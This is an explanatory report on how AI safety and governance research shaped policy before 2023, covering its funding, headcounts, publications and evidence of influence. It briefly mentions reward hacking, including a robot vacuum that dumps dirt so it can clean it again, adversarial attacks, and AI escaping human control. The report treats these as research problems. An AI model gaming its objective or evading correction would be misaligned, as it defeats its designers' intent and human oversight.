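# How AI safety and governance research influenced policy before 2023

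## What was the AI safety and governance research community, and what counts as influence?

AI safety and governance research is the study of how advanced artificial intelligence could do serious harm, and of what engineers, companies and governments could do to prevent it. Between about 2013 and the end of 2022, most of this work was done by a small community in university centres, think tanks, charities and a few AI companies, mainly in Britain and the United States. Its members often wrote about systems that nobody had yet built, and wanted governments and companies to prepare for them in advance. Some of their proposals later appeared in laws, official strategies and company practice, but it is harder to establish whether they appeared there because of the community's work.

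### Safety, governance and ethics

AI safety research aims to prevent unintended or harmful behaviour by AI systems. The phrase used to refer to practical work such as stopping self-driving cars from crashing, as ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia* notes. In its newer sense, it refers to a field that tries to make AI systems do what their designers intend, a goal known as alignment. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace this field to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that a machine far more intelligent than people might escape human control and even cause human extinction. In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* restated this concern as five engineering problems: avoiding harmful side effects, preventing reward hacking (scoring well on an objective without doing the intended task),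 overseeing work that people cannot check piece by piece, exploring safely during learning, and staying reliable when conditions differ from those in training.

How large the field looks depends on who defines it. *AI safety* (2020), a bibliometric survey, searched for papers on ethics, policy, fairness, explainability and privacy alongside reward hacking and value alignment. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) examine the simplest broad definition, which counts any project that aims to reduce harm from AI as safety research, and argue that it fits poorly with how people in the field talk. That definition will produce a far larger count than one limited to people who worry about losing control of machines.

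AI governance research studies the norms, laws, institutions and company policies that shape how people develop and use AI. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the largest funder of this work, distinguished such research from "practice and influence", meaning efforts to get good ideas implemented, and funded both. Luke Muehlhauser explained its thinking in a late 2020 essay, *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*. Open Philanthropy's main concern was transformative AI, meaning software with at least as profound an effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution. This concern was rooted in longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a central moral priority. Muehlhauser acknowledged that relatively few people in AI governance shared this focus. Open Philanthropy was willing to fund people with no interest in transformative AI if their work seemed likely to help, so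 a grant is poor evidence of what its recipient believed.

AI ethics research studies harms that AI systems already cause, such as biased decisions, surveillance and a lack of accountability. It grew out of critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science. Roytburg and Miller write that ethics researchers tend to blame the social system that produced the data and deployed the AI, while safety researchers tend to blame a badly specified objective. The two fields had largely different researchers and funders. Piper (2022), in *There are two factions working to prevent AI dangers*, found both kinds of team at universities and major AI companies that August, though fewer companies had an alignment team.

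Relations between AI ethics and AI safety researchers were poor. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) recounts a November 2022 talk in which Scott Aaronson, a quantum-computing expert on leave at OpenAI, said he had until recently thought the two names meant nearly the same thing, but had since learned that the camps "despise each other". Häggström, who places himself mostly on the safety side, thinks the quip was exaggerated. The camps quarrelled mainly over attention and money. Ethics researchers complained that talk of extinction drew both away from people AI was already hurting.

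Roytburg and Miller tried to measure the separation. They sorted 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 by keyword and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed inside one camp. But by the same keywords, about half of the researchers with two or more papers had written about both subjects, and half the period falls after 2022. The study also leaves out preprints. That matters because AI safety still had no independent conference in 2021, according to *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021), and much of its debate took place outside academia, in what Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* calls its own intellectual ecosystem.

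The two camps also shared common ground, which complicates any claim of influence. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) traces their deepest disagreement to the factual question of how likely AI is to get out of control. Yet it finds that both camps distrusted companies' commitment to responsibility, wanted stronger regulation and supported many of the same policies. A legal duty to test or explain an AI system might therefore have come from either. For the years before 2023, the ethics literature is often the more obvious source. The research project Shaping AI reviewed English-language expert controversies about AI from 2012 to 2022 and found disputes over facial recognition, bias, transparency, misinformation, workers' treatment and environmental cost.

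Political scientists use the term epistemic community for a network of recognised experts who share beliefs about cause and effect and a common policy aim. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) applies the term broadly, to engineers, academics and campaigners, so the successes it lists include the campaign by Google employees that pushed the company out of a Pentagon contract in 2018. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes a narrower group of people who shared an interest in existential risk (threats to humanity's survival), longtermism and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions held that group together. Disputes about the influence of "AI safety" usually concern this narrower group.

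### Chronology, 2013 to 2022

Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk were already active when the period began and remained important throughout. Most of the dates up to 2017 come from Belfield, himself a researcher at the Cambridge centre, and the information on grants comes from Open Philanthropy's list.

- Early 2013: campaigners launch the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which seeks an international ban on autonomous weapons.
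- 2014: Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*, the book that brings many later researchers into the field.
- December 2014: a group on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning gives AI ethics an early meeting place.
- January 2015: a conference in Puerto Rico leads to a research agenda and an open letter on safe and beneficial AI.
- December 2015: OpenAI starts up as a non-profit laboratory.
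- August 2016: the Center for Human-Compatible AI opens at Berkeley.
- September 2016: companies and charities form the Partnership on AI to work out good practice.
- October 2016: the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence opens at Cambridge.
- January 2017: a conference at Asilomar, California, produces a set of AI principles.
- November 2017: the AI Now Institute, a centre of ethics research, opens in New York.
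- 2018: Open Philanthropy funds Allan Dafoe's governance research at FHI, the base of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI).
- 2019: Open Philanthropy funds the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University in Washington.
- November 2022: the cryptocurrency exchange FTX goes bankrupt, and its Future Fund, a large new donor, dissolves.
- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.

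The event in the last entry changed how people could influence AI policy. Until then, researchers had mostly had to approach officials themselves. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and more than 30,000 people signed. Ahmed and colleagues describe how existential risk quickly became a regular topic in the news and how policymakers on both sides of the Atlantic turned to the safety community for solutions.

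The end of 2022 is a natural place to stop tracing influence. A 2019 proposal that reappears in a 2021 government draft has fairly few possible sources. By mid-2023, so many people were publicly proposing the same things that there were too many possible sources to sort through. But laws take years, so the fate of an early proposal is often settled only after 2022.

### Four levels of uptake

Uptake means that a government or company uses a proposal. In an invented example, a think tank researcher proposes in 2017 that any company about to release a powerful AI system should first have an outside team try to make it misbehave, and should send the results to a regulator. This proposal is a policy ask, which is a request specific enough for an official or a manager to act on. It could then move up through four levels of uptake.

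1. Discussed. A parliamentary committee questions the researcher about outside testing, and the exchange goes into the transcript.
2. Named in a non-binding document. The government's AI strategy recommends outside testing, but no company has to do anything.
3. Written into a draft rule. A ministry publishes a bill with a clause that requires the test before release.
4. In force as law or working practice. Parliament passes the bill, the clause takes effect and companies file their first reports. A company that adopts the test unprompted, and keeps to it, also reaches this level.

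The proposal may not reach level four intact. Legislators may delete the clause, or they may let companies use their own staff as testers, so that the law requires testing but not the independence the researcher cared about. Even reaching level four doesn't show how much the research contributed. If an accident had already led the ministry to decide to require tests, the proposal would be at level four, but its counterfactual influence, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the research, would be close to zero.

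A high level of influence doesn't prove benefit either. Open Philanthropy worried a good deal about sign uncertainty, or not knowing whether achieving a goal would do good or harm. In Muehlhauser's example, a $1 million grant with a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and a 60% chance of achieving nothing is worth 40 units on average. If the grant instead has a 40% chance of producing that benefit, a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm, and a 40% chance of achieving nothing, the average drops to 20. He also gave the example of tighter regulation, which might reduce catastrophic risk or might allow countries with lower safety standards to take the lead.

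### Evidence of influence

Claims of influence rest on five kinds of evidence: matching text, a dated sequence, officials' own testimony, citations, and the movement of staff into government. A 1991 American law shows how convincing the first three can look together. As the Soviet Union broke up, two foundations funded a task force, including the physicist Ash Carter, that wrote a report on the danger of loose nuclear weapons. Shortly before the report came out, the task force briefed Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Later that year the senators introduced a bill, which Carter had helped draft, to pay for securing and dismantling the weapons. Nunn later said the report had an "astounding effect".

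Open Philanthropy cites this story as an inspiration for its grants, but adds in a footnote that, according to a later book by Carter and William Perry, the senators and their staff were already working on a similar scheme when Carter came to brief them. Carter had reason to claim the idea for himself, which makes the admission more believable. His report may still have sped up the bill, improved it or won over other senators; Nunn recalled building a consensus within three or four weeks. But the sequence of events, the shared drafting and the testimony would look much the same whether the report supplied the idea or only helped advance it.

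Dates can also mislead because researchers and officials often react to the same event, and because drafts circulate before publication, so the order of publication can be the reverse of the true order. Matching text is better evidence when the wording is unusual, such as an odd definition or threshold. A common phrase like "safe and beneficial" proves very little. A lack of matching text is also weak evidence, because government lawyers rewrite what they borrow and some of what they read is never made public. Matthijs Maas estimated that his literature review, *Advanced AI Governance*, captured at best about 70% of the work on many of its questions, partly because much of the important writing was unpublished.

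Testimony from officials is valuable but often vague. Belfield reports that Margrethe Vestager, a European commissioner, strongly indicated that coming EU rules would build on the work of the Commission's expert group on AI. The group had 52 members from universities, civil society and industry, so her statement alone doesn't show that safety researchers influenced the rules. Politicians also like to show that experts support their decisions, so they may overstate the experts' influence.

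Researchers' accounts of their own influence are even less reliable. In surveys of British health research, the share who claimed an effect on policy ran from 13% in one funding programme to 73% in another, according to *The impact generated by publicly and charity-funded research in the United Kingdom*. Some of that gap must reflect real differences between programmes, but surely not all of it. Funders have a stake too. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, Muehlhauser later credited most concrete progress on the worst AI risks, arguably including American controls on chip exports, to dozens of people who worked for years behind the scenes. He was well placed to know, but his employer funded the field he was describing. Critics can also have reasons to make the influence sound large. Bristow and colleagues record a complaint from ethics researchers that the other camp was better at getting sympathetic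 people into influential positions.

Studies from other fields give good reason to distrust citations as a measure of influence, even though they seem more objective. Newson, Rychetnik and colleagues (2018), in *Does citation matter?*, collected 86 documents on childhood obesity policy in New South Wales. They could find 28% of the documents only by asking the health ministry, and only 21 of the 86 were publicly available and cited peer-reviewed obesity research. They often could not tell how the cited research had affected policy. Research can solve a policy problem directly (instrumental use), slowly change how officials think (conceptual use) or justify a decision already made for other reasons (symbolic use). A reference list looks the same in each case, and conceptual use may leave no reference at all.

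A paper's prominence also inflates its count of policy citations. *Uncovering drivers of climate research in policy with pretrained language models* compared climate papers cited in policy documents with similar papers that were not. At the time of the policy citation, the first group already averaged 24 academic citations, compared with 6.6 for the second. Incomplete databases, by contrast, lower the count. *Policy documents as sources for measuring societal impact* found a policy mention for only 1.2% of 191,276 climate papers, partly because the tracking service had only recently begun to cover policy documents.

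Staff movement may be the most important channel of influence, and it is probably the hardest to assess. Ahmed and colleagues argue that the community will keep a voice in the debate because its members have spread through companies, universities and policy organisations. A person can bring an idea into a ministry without leaving any text that matches the research. But governments also hire experts because they have already decided to act, and a new official mostly works on what the minister wants. A former employer doesn't show what someone thinks either, since many people in AI governance did not share their funder's concerns. A hire is much stronger evidence of influence when drafts or colleagues' accounts show what the person changed after arriving.

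## How many people did this work, and who paid for it?

By rough estimates, the equivalent of about 400 people worldwide worked full time in 2022 on preventing advanced AI from causing a catastrophe as bad as human extinction. Roughly three-quarters did technical research, leaving perhaps 100 for governance. Open Philanthropy paid for much of the governance work.

### Headcounts for 2022

The most detailed count is by McAleese (2022), in *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*. He estimated how many people worked on existential risk from AI at each organisation he knew of, then added up the estimates. His unit was the full-time equivalent (FTE), so two people working 20 hours a week count as one. Where he could, he used staff pages or asked employees. Otherwise he counted people who had written safety papers and posts, or relied on LinkedIn.

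He arrived at 277 technical and 86 non-technical FTE, which he rounded to 300 and 100. The largest technical employers were Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, with 25, and DeepMind and OpenAI, with 20 each. On the non-technical side, CSET, GovAI, OpenAI and DeepMind had about 10 each, and every other organisation he named had fewer than 10.

Readers soon found problems with McAleese's count. He had at first treated the Alignment Forum, a website for technical research, as an organisation, and one reader pointed out that many of its authors were already counted under their employers. McAleese then looked up each recent author and found about 80 who worked nowhere else on his list. Some were independent researchers and others were trainees or students, so calling all of them researchers is generous. Another reader thought the non-technical figure, then 93, should be about 55, partly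 because few people at CSET or the two Cambridge centres worked on safety in McAleese's sense. McAleese cut several entries but kept CSET at 10.

He got his range for the total, 140 to 761, by adding up the lowest plausible figure for every organisation and then the highest. That would be right only if he had erred in the same direction everywhere. Mistakes about individual organisations would partly cancel out, which makes the range too wide, although a mistake about what counts as safety work would not.

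The other main estimate comes from Hilton (2023), *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, written for 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice. He put the total at around 400 people, with 90% confidence that it lay between 200 and 1,000. He made three estimates and took their geometric mean (the cube root of their product). For governance, the three estimates were 151, 100 and 81, which give a mean of about 107.

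| Estimate | Technical FTE | Governance and other FTE | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese | 277 (99–558) | 86 (41–203) | List of organisations, plus people outside them |
| Hilton, first estimate | 196 (76–536) | 151 (51–359) | AI Watch, a database of people and organisations in the field |
| Hilton, second estimate | 580 (125–1,848) | 100 (48–268) | Adds a share of related academic work |
| Hilton, third estimate | 267 (110–552) | 81 (36–193) | McAleese's count, slightly recategorised |

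McAleese's ranges are meant to cover 95% of the probability and Hilton's 90%. The two headline totals agree partly because Hilton used McAleese's count as one of his three inputs, as the last row shows.

The AI Watch figures are the better test of McAleese's, and they show fewer technical people than his but more in governance. Much of the technical gap probably comes from the 80 people McAleese counted outside his listed organisations, since Hilton went through the database one organisation at a time. Without them McAleese's figure would be 197, close to Hilton's 196, though a match that close must be partly luck. The governance total depends heavily on how many of CSET's staff are included. CSET had more than 50 full-time staff by August 2021, so counting all of them would add at least 40 people to McAleese's 86. Hilton also warned that AI Watch might miss organisations, count some people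 twice or include people who had left.

Including academics changes the count even more. Hilton's second estimate adapts one by Gavin Leech, who treated a proportion of ordinary university research as relevant to existential risk. This nearly triples the technical figure. Whether such research should count depends on how safety work is defined. For example, a computer scientist who makes image-recognition software harder to fool does work that many safety researchers want done, but she may never have heard of them.

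Both counts include company staff, but only those who work on safety itself. McAleese counted 75 FTE at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, about a fifth of his total. Hilton left out engineers who build systems that safety researchers might use, people still training for the field, and anyone whose work on AI ethics or other AI risks helped only indirectly. Leaving out AI ethics work matters most for a history of policy, because ethics researchers also wanted stronger regulation. Hilton separately estimated support staff, very roughly, at 770, with a 90% range from 2 to 2,357.

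### Growth before and after 2022

The community had been much smaller a few years earlier. McAleese cites Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, who put the number of technical researchers at about 30 in 2017 and 100 in 2022. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) reports that DeepMind had only three or four full-time safety researchers at the end of 2016, most of whom had just arrived. The largest group then was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that works on the mathematics of alignment, with seven research fellows.

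McAleese's own growth rate of 28% a year since 2000 is weaker evidence. He had no headcounts for most years, so he assumed that each organisation grew linearly from zero at its founding to its size in 2022.

Three years later he repeated the count. His *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) gives about 600 technical and 500 non-technical FTE, apparently a doubling of the technical total and a fivefold rise in the non-technical one. But the second list of non-technical organisations is far longer than the first. About 195 of the 500 worked at bodies that did not exist in 2022, including 50 at the European AI Office, who are officials enforcing a law. Roughly another 130 were at organisations that existed in 2022 but that McAleese had not then counted as non-technical, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, both closer to AI ethics. He would therefore have found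 more than 86 people in 2022 if he had used his later definition. The twelve organisations named on both lists a little more than doubled, from 76 FTE to 166.

### Funding from 2014 to 2018

In 2014 FHI and MIRI did almost all the work on AI safety and spent a combined $1.75 million. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* puts the field's total spending at $3.3 million in 2015 and $6.6 million in 2016, with a forecast of $10.5 million for 2017. These figures leave out near-term AI policy, and the company share is little more than a guess based on $300,000 per researcher.

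These figures also count money in the year researchers spent it, so they are lower than the grants announced in the same years. In January 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million, mostly for technical work, to a research programme run by the Future of Life Institute, according to CSER (2015), the Cambridge centre he advised. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000. Tegmark's *And the winners are…* (2015) reports that the institute received almost 300 proposals and chose 37 teams to share about $7 million over three years. Some of the money went to policy research. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) reports a £1 million grant to FHI and CSER that covered both policy and technical work. But the spending estimate assumes that the teams spent none of their grants until 2016.

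The best guide to governance funding is Open Philanthropy's 2020 list of 37 grants it made at least partly for their effect on AI governance. Many recipients also did other work, so Muehlhauser guessed how much of each grant supported governance.

| Year | Over 90% governance | 35–90% | Under 35% | All grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2016 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 2017 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
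| 2018 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| 2019 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 2020 | 14 | 0 | 3 | 17 |

Fourteen of the 22 grants that went almost entirely to governance were made in 2020. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, so most of these recipients had little more than a year to produce work that could affect the first draft.

Grant sizes varied enormously, so the number of grants is a poor guide to the amount of money. AI Impacts, a small group that studies strategic questions about advanced AI, received $32,000 in 2016 (Open Philanthropy, *AI Impacts — General Support (2016)*, 2017). In March 2017, FHI received $1,995,425 (Open Philanthropy, *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support*, 2017), and OpenAI was awarded $30 million over three years (Open Philanthropy, *OpenAI general support*, 2017).

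The OpenAI grant shows how hard it is to estimate this funding precisely. At $10 million a year, it nearly equalled the forecast for the entire field in 2017. But it was general support, which OpenAI could spend on building AI as well as on making it safe. Muehlhauser guessed that between 35% and 90% of the $30 million total supported governance, or $10.5 million to $27 million.

Open Philanthropy also funded technical safety research during this period, through grants that are not on the governance list. In October 2017, MIRI received a three-year grant of $3.75 million, according to Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support*. In 2019, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI another $2,652,500 over two years.

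### CSET and the dominance of one funder

The largest governance grant went to the think tank CSET. Open Philanthropy committed $55 million over five years to set it up in January 2019. That was $11 million a year, more than the whole field had spent on AI safety in 2016. In *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, Open Philanthropy explained that it wanted officials to have better advice because it expected governments to face growing demands to act on AI. It also thought American security officials paid too much attention to technological superiority and too little to accidents and arms races.

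Open Philanthropy's grant to CSET, the biggest investment in AI governance before 2023, was meant to help officials become well informed. But Open Philanthropy also worried about what officials might do. It listed as a risk of the grant that CSET might draw attention to AI and so lead to premature regulation, which it thought could be harmful.

The bet also depended on CSET's first director, Jason Matheny, who had run the US intelligence community's research agency. Open Philanthropy wrote that it would have to reconsider its support if he left. It gave another $8 million in January 2021, while Matheny was still in charge. By August Dewey Murdick was director, but Open Philanthropy increased its support again, adding $38.92 million over three years. With the original grant, these came to about $102 million. CSET put the August increase at $42 million and its total funding for 2019 to 2025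 at more than $100 million.

CSET had other donors, including the Hewlett Foundation, whose support for its work on AI and cybersecurity reached $5 million over five years, by CSET's account. That was about a twentieth of what Open Philanthropy gave. GovAI received far less than CSET. Open Philanthropy reports granting it $2,537,600 over two years, following earlier support in May 2020. Any total for "AI governance funding" therefore largely reflects money for CSET, much of whose work concerned China, cybersecurity and military competition. McAleese counted only a small part of CSET's staff as safety researchers, so the funding totals and the headcounts cover overlapping but different groups of people.

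Open Philanthropy's AI programme eventually made more than 240 grants worth over $370 million, according to its undated *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. More than a quarter of that money went to CSET. Most of the money came from the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook.

About half of the 86 non-technical FTE in McAleese's table worked at Open Philanthropy (five) or at organisations on its list of governance grants (37). That count may be too high, because it includes ten people at OpenAI, whose grant had run out by 2022, but it also misses organisations first funded after the list stops in 2020. Companies paid for their own safety teams, and a few other rich donors, such as the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, supported non-profits. Even so, a governance researcher outside a company who lost Open Philanthropy's support would have had few other funders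 to turn to.

Open Philanthropy did little to change this. Karnofsky wrote in *Our Progress in 2020 and Plans for 2021* that finding other donors would remain a relatively low priority. Open Philanthropy had also set aside its work on evaluating its own impact, after staff changes and a decision to look for new causes. AI was only one of the causes it funded. In 2020 it gave over $200 million in total, half of it to charities recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator. Its spending on AI governance varied with the time its staff had and the opportunities they found.

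### The FTX Future Fund

For a few months in 2022, it looked as if the field would have a second major funder. The FTX Future Fund opened in February and planned to give away between $100 million and $1 billion by the end of the year. It supported projects meant to improve humanity's long-term prospects, including AI safety. In the fund's first public update, in June, its staff described the work as a test of how to give money away at scale.

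The fund closed in November, after nine months, when FTX collapsed. *Future Fund*, an encyclopaedia entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the fund's grants at around $100 million across all causes, about half of what Open Philanthropy gave to all causes in 2020. Researchers who had planned around a second large donor again depended mainly on Open Philanthropy.

The FTX money probably had little effect on policy before 2023. The European Commission had published its draft AI Act ten months before the fund opened, and someone hired with a grant made in the spring of 2022 would barely have had time to finish a first report by the end of the year. The money may have affected governance research mainly by encouraging plans that the field later could not afford.

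### How this compares with corporate lobbying

Technology companies were trying to influence many of the same officials. Corporate Europe Observatory's *The lobbying ghost in the machine* describes intense pressure from American companies at every stage of the EU's AI Act, partly through experts the industry funded. The organisation campaigns against corporate lobbying, so it had reason to stress the industry's power, but it based its account on documents it had obtained from the process.

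The cost of that effort is harder to estimate. Companies that lobby the US federal government report their total spending each quarter and list the subjects they raised, but they do not have to divide the total by subject. The EU's Transparency Register asks for a yearly figure that covers all lobbying of the EU institutions. Google's or Microsoft's total therefore combines AI with competition law, privacy, tax and every other subject the company lobbied on. Comparing that total with a grant for AI governance would exaggerate the companies' spending advantage on AI, and the registers do not contain the data needed to correct for this.

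The grants mostly paid for work other than lobbying. CSET used its money to employ researchers, who had produced more than 120 reports by August 2021, and American law limits how much lobbying a charity can do. A company pays lobbyists to argue for its position. Grants and lobbying budgets are therefore not directly comparable, even where both went towards influencing the same official.

The two sides also overlapped. McAleese estimated that about 20 of the 86 non-technical FTE worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, though he had low confidence in both figures. DeepMind belonged to Google's parent company, and Google lobbied on the AI Act. Some people counted in the safety community therefore worked for a business with a large stake in how strict the rules would be.

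## What did the community publish, and for whom?

Counts of AI safety papers from before 2023 range from 9 at three leading conferences in 2019 to about 30,000 articles worldwide from 2017 to 2022. The largest counts include most research on making AI reliable, fair or understandable, nearly all of it by people outside the safety community. The community itself produced more forum posts than papers and wrote mainly for other researchers. Officials could act on only a small part of what it published.

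### How many papers?

The largest count comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a CSET project that tracks scientific publications. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* counts about 30,000 articles from 2017 to 2022. Safety research grew by 315% over that period, while AI research as a whole grew by 121%, according to ETO's *The state of global AI research*. Safety still made up only 2% of AI research.

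ETO trained a machine-learning model to pick out the articles. ETO calls its definition very broad and warns that the model sometimes includes articles that don't belong. The results covered gender bias and algorithmic fairness, which many people would call AI ethics. ETO's *Who cares about trust* reports that a separate CSET search for "trustworthy AI" found 29,858 articles over five years. ETO notes that the two definitions overlap.

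The figures also change between editions. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, published a year later, gives about 45,000 articles for 2018 to 2023, although five of those six years were also covered in the earlier edition. ETO reports a big jump in 2023, but changes in the underlying data probably account for some of the increase, because the share of articles with American authors also fell from 40% to 30%, a large drop for one new year to cause.

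The safety community can't have written most of these articles. ETO's first total averages 5,000 a year, so McAleese's 277 technical FTE would each have had to write 18 a year to produce them all. The most productive organisations in ETO's table for 2019 to 2024 are large computer science centres, led by Carnegie Mellon University with 646 articles and Tsinghua University with 588.

Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, used a narrower definition that covered robustness (preventing failures in unusual or hostile conditions), interpretability (understanding what happens inside a system) and reward learning (having a system infer its goal from people). They ran a keyword search on a CSET map that groups papers by their citations to one another, which gave them 42 groups. They narrowed these to 13 by reading a selection of titles, then sampled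 papers from each and kept the eight groups in which at least 40% of the sampled papers looked relevant. Those eight groups contained 15,197 papers, less than 1% of the more than 1.9 million papers in groups that were mostly about AI.

Toner and Acharya estimated that only about 12,500 of their 15,197 papers concerned safety, and warned that the groups they had dropped probably contained other relevant papers. The largest group, with 4,406 papers, dealt almost entirely with adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make an AI system fail. Much of the reward-learning research seemed to be done for reasons other than safety, such as making robots more responsive to their users.

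Toner and Acharya also found a group of 1,268 papers, including *Superintelligence* and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, that looks much more like the community's own work. They judged about 41% of these papers, or roughly 520, relevant to AI safety, but left the group out of their total because it was not mainly technical.

Conference papers give the smallest numbers. The three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, accepted 9 safety papers in 2019, 48 in 2022 and 999 in 2026, before that year's NeurIPS. A language model classified the papers by their titles and abstracts, with fairness as a separate category. Five of the nine papers from 2019 were backed by a known safety organisation or funder. These figures leave out rejected papers and the large amount of work in this field that researchers never submitted to conferences.

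The count also depends on which institutions are included. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) looked only at generative AI papers from five big AI companies and six American universities, from January 2020 to March 2025, and they included policy research. They found 1,178 safety and reliability papers among 9,439, or about one in eight. OpenAlex, the publication database they used, held no papers from Anthropic, so they collected those from the company's website. Any count based on OpenAlex alone would miss them.

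*Understanding AI alignment research* (Kirchner, Smith and colleagues, 2022) is the best source on the community's own writing. By mid-2022, the team had collected 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum, 1,326 from blogs and personal websites, 707 preprints and 323 reports available only as PDFs. There were about three forum posts for every preprint. The team's definition was broad and included 278 blog posts from Qualia Computing, a site mainly about consciousness.

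Kirchner and colleagues used software to sort forum posts and preprints into five groups by similarity. The group they labelled AI governance had 383 of the 3,201 items (12%), and these tended to be forum posts. The sorting left out reports that think tanks such as CSET published on their own websites, so it understates governance research.

### Writing for researchers and funders

The open letter of January 2015 grew out of the Future of Life Institute's Puerto Rico conference, held on 2–4 January. More than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed by 11 January, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). They included DeepMind's three founders, as well as Bostrom and Yudkowsky. The prominent names on the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) also include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and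 Yann LeCun, three of the best-known researchers in machine learning.

The signatories recommended more research on making AI systems "robust and beneficial", so that the systems do what people want. They did not mention extinction or ask governments to do anything, which is probably partly why people who disagreed sharply about the risks could all sign. A rich donor could act on the letter immediately, and on 15 January Musk announced his $10 million for research grants to carry out its recommendations, as Stop Killer Robots reported. For officials, the letter offered at most an argument for spending more on research.

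A research agenda accompanied the letter and later appeared in a journal as Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015), *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote for researchers choosing a subject and for funders choosing researchers. They divided the problem of reliable AI into four parts:

- Verification: proving that a system meets its formal requirements.
- Validity: making sure that a system which meets those requirements doesn't behave badly anyway.
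- Security: stopping outsiders from manipulating it.
- Control: keeping the ability to correct it after it starts running.

Their example of a validity problem is a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. It can score well by dumping its dirt on the floor and cleaning it up again. The designers should have specified a clean floor instead.

On policy, the agenda listed research questions rather than the answers an official would have wanted. Russell and colleagues asked which policies were worth studying, how governments might enact them and how to judge them, for instance by whether anyone could verify compliance. They also asked whether it was possible to define autonomy precisely enough to ban autonomous weapons, which anyone drafting such a ban would need to know. One of the few specific institutions they mentioned was a Federal Robotics Commission, which the law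 professor Ryan Calo had proposed.

The Asilomar principles of January 2017 were the best-known statement of principles. The Future of Life Institute wanted to find out whether the AI community had a shared vision. According to the institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the organisers reviewed existing reports, listed many views on how to manage AI and tried to distil the list into principles. CSER (2017) described the resulting 23 principles as a major outcome of the Asilomar conference, which brought together people from universities and companies. The institute later counted signatures from 1,200 AI and robotics researchers and 2,342 other people.

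Some of the principles concern research. Principle 1 is that researchers should try to create beneficial intelligence, not "undirected intelligence", and Principle 2 is that investors in AI should also fund work on its beneficial use. Other principles concern much more advanced systems. Principle 22 calls for strict safety and control measures for AI that could rapidly improve or copy itself.

An official would struggle to enforce any of the Asilomar AI Principles. *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency* gives the example of principle 17, which calls on those who control advanced AI to respect and improve the social and civic processes that a healthy society depends on. People disagree about what a healthy society is, so the principle has "a wide range of possible meanings", and the public has to trust technology companies to choose a reasonable one. A legislature could endorse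 all 23 principles without obliging anyone to do anything, as the California Legislature did in *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023).

Technical papers had a narrower readership. Toner and Acharya describe *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* as a paper by AI researchers for AI researchers. It proposed experiments. A regulator can't require companies to prevent reward hacking without a test that detects it, and in 2016 the researchers were still working out how to study the problem.

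Some technical ideas reached legal texts quite quickly. A 2014 paper showed that changes too small for a person to notice could make an image classifier label a school bus as an ostrich. Seven years later, the European Commission's draft AI Act listed such inputs, known as adversarial examples, among the attacks that makers of high-risk systems should guard against where appropriate. This is weak evidence of the safety community's influence, because research on adversarial examples had become a large field of its own by then, and computer-security researchers had obvious reasons to care about it.

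Forum posts were often more radical than anything the community addressed to outsiders. In December 2022 Katja Grace of AI Impacts posted *Let's think about slowing down AI* to persuade her colleagues in the community that they had been too quick to dismiss slowing AI down and should give the option serious thought. Before an official could use the idea, somebody would have had to decide which research to slow, in which countries and how.

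### Writing for officials

Matthijs Maas's 2023 review, *Advanced AI Governance*, is the fullest survey of the governance literature. Maas divided the literature into work that clarifies the problem, work that identifies who could act and how, and work that proposes policies. He found more organised research on the problem than on drafting "policy products", his term for specific, legible proposals that someone can present to a decision-maker.

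The imbalance was probably greater at the end of 2022, because several of the most specific proposals Maas lists, including a temporary pause on training the largest systems and a licensing regime for frontier AI, date from 2023. But the unpublished work he missed probably included private memos to officials, so the published record may make the community look more theoretical than it was.

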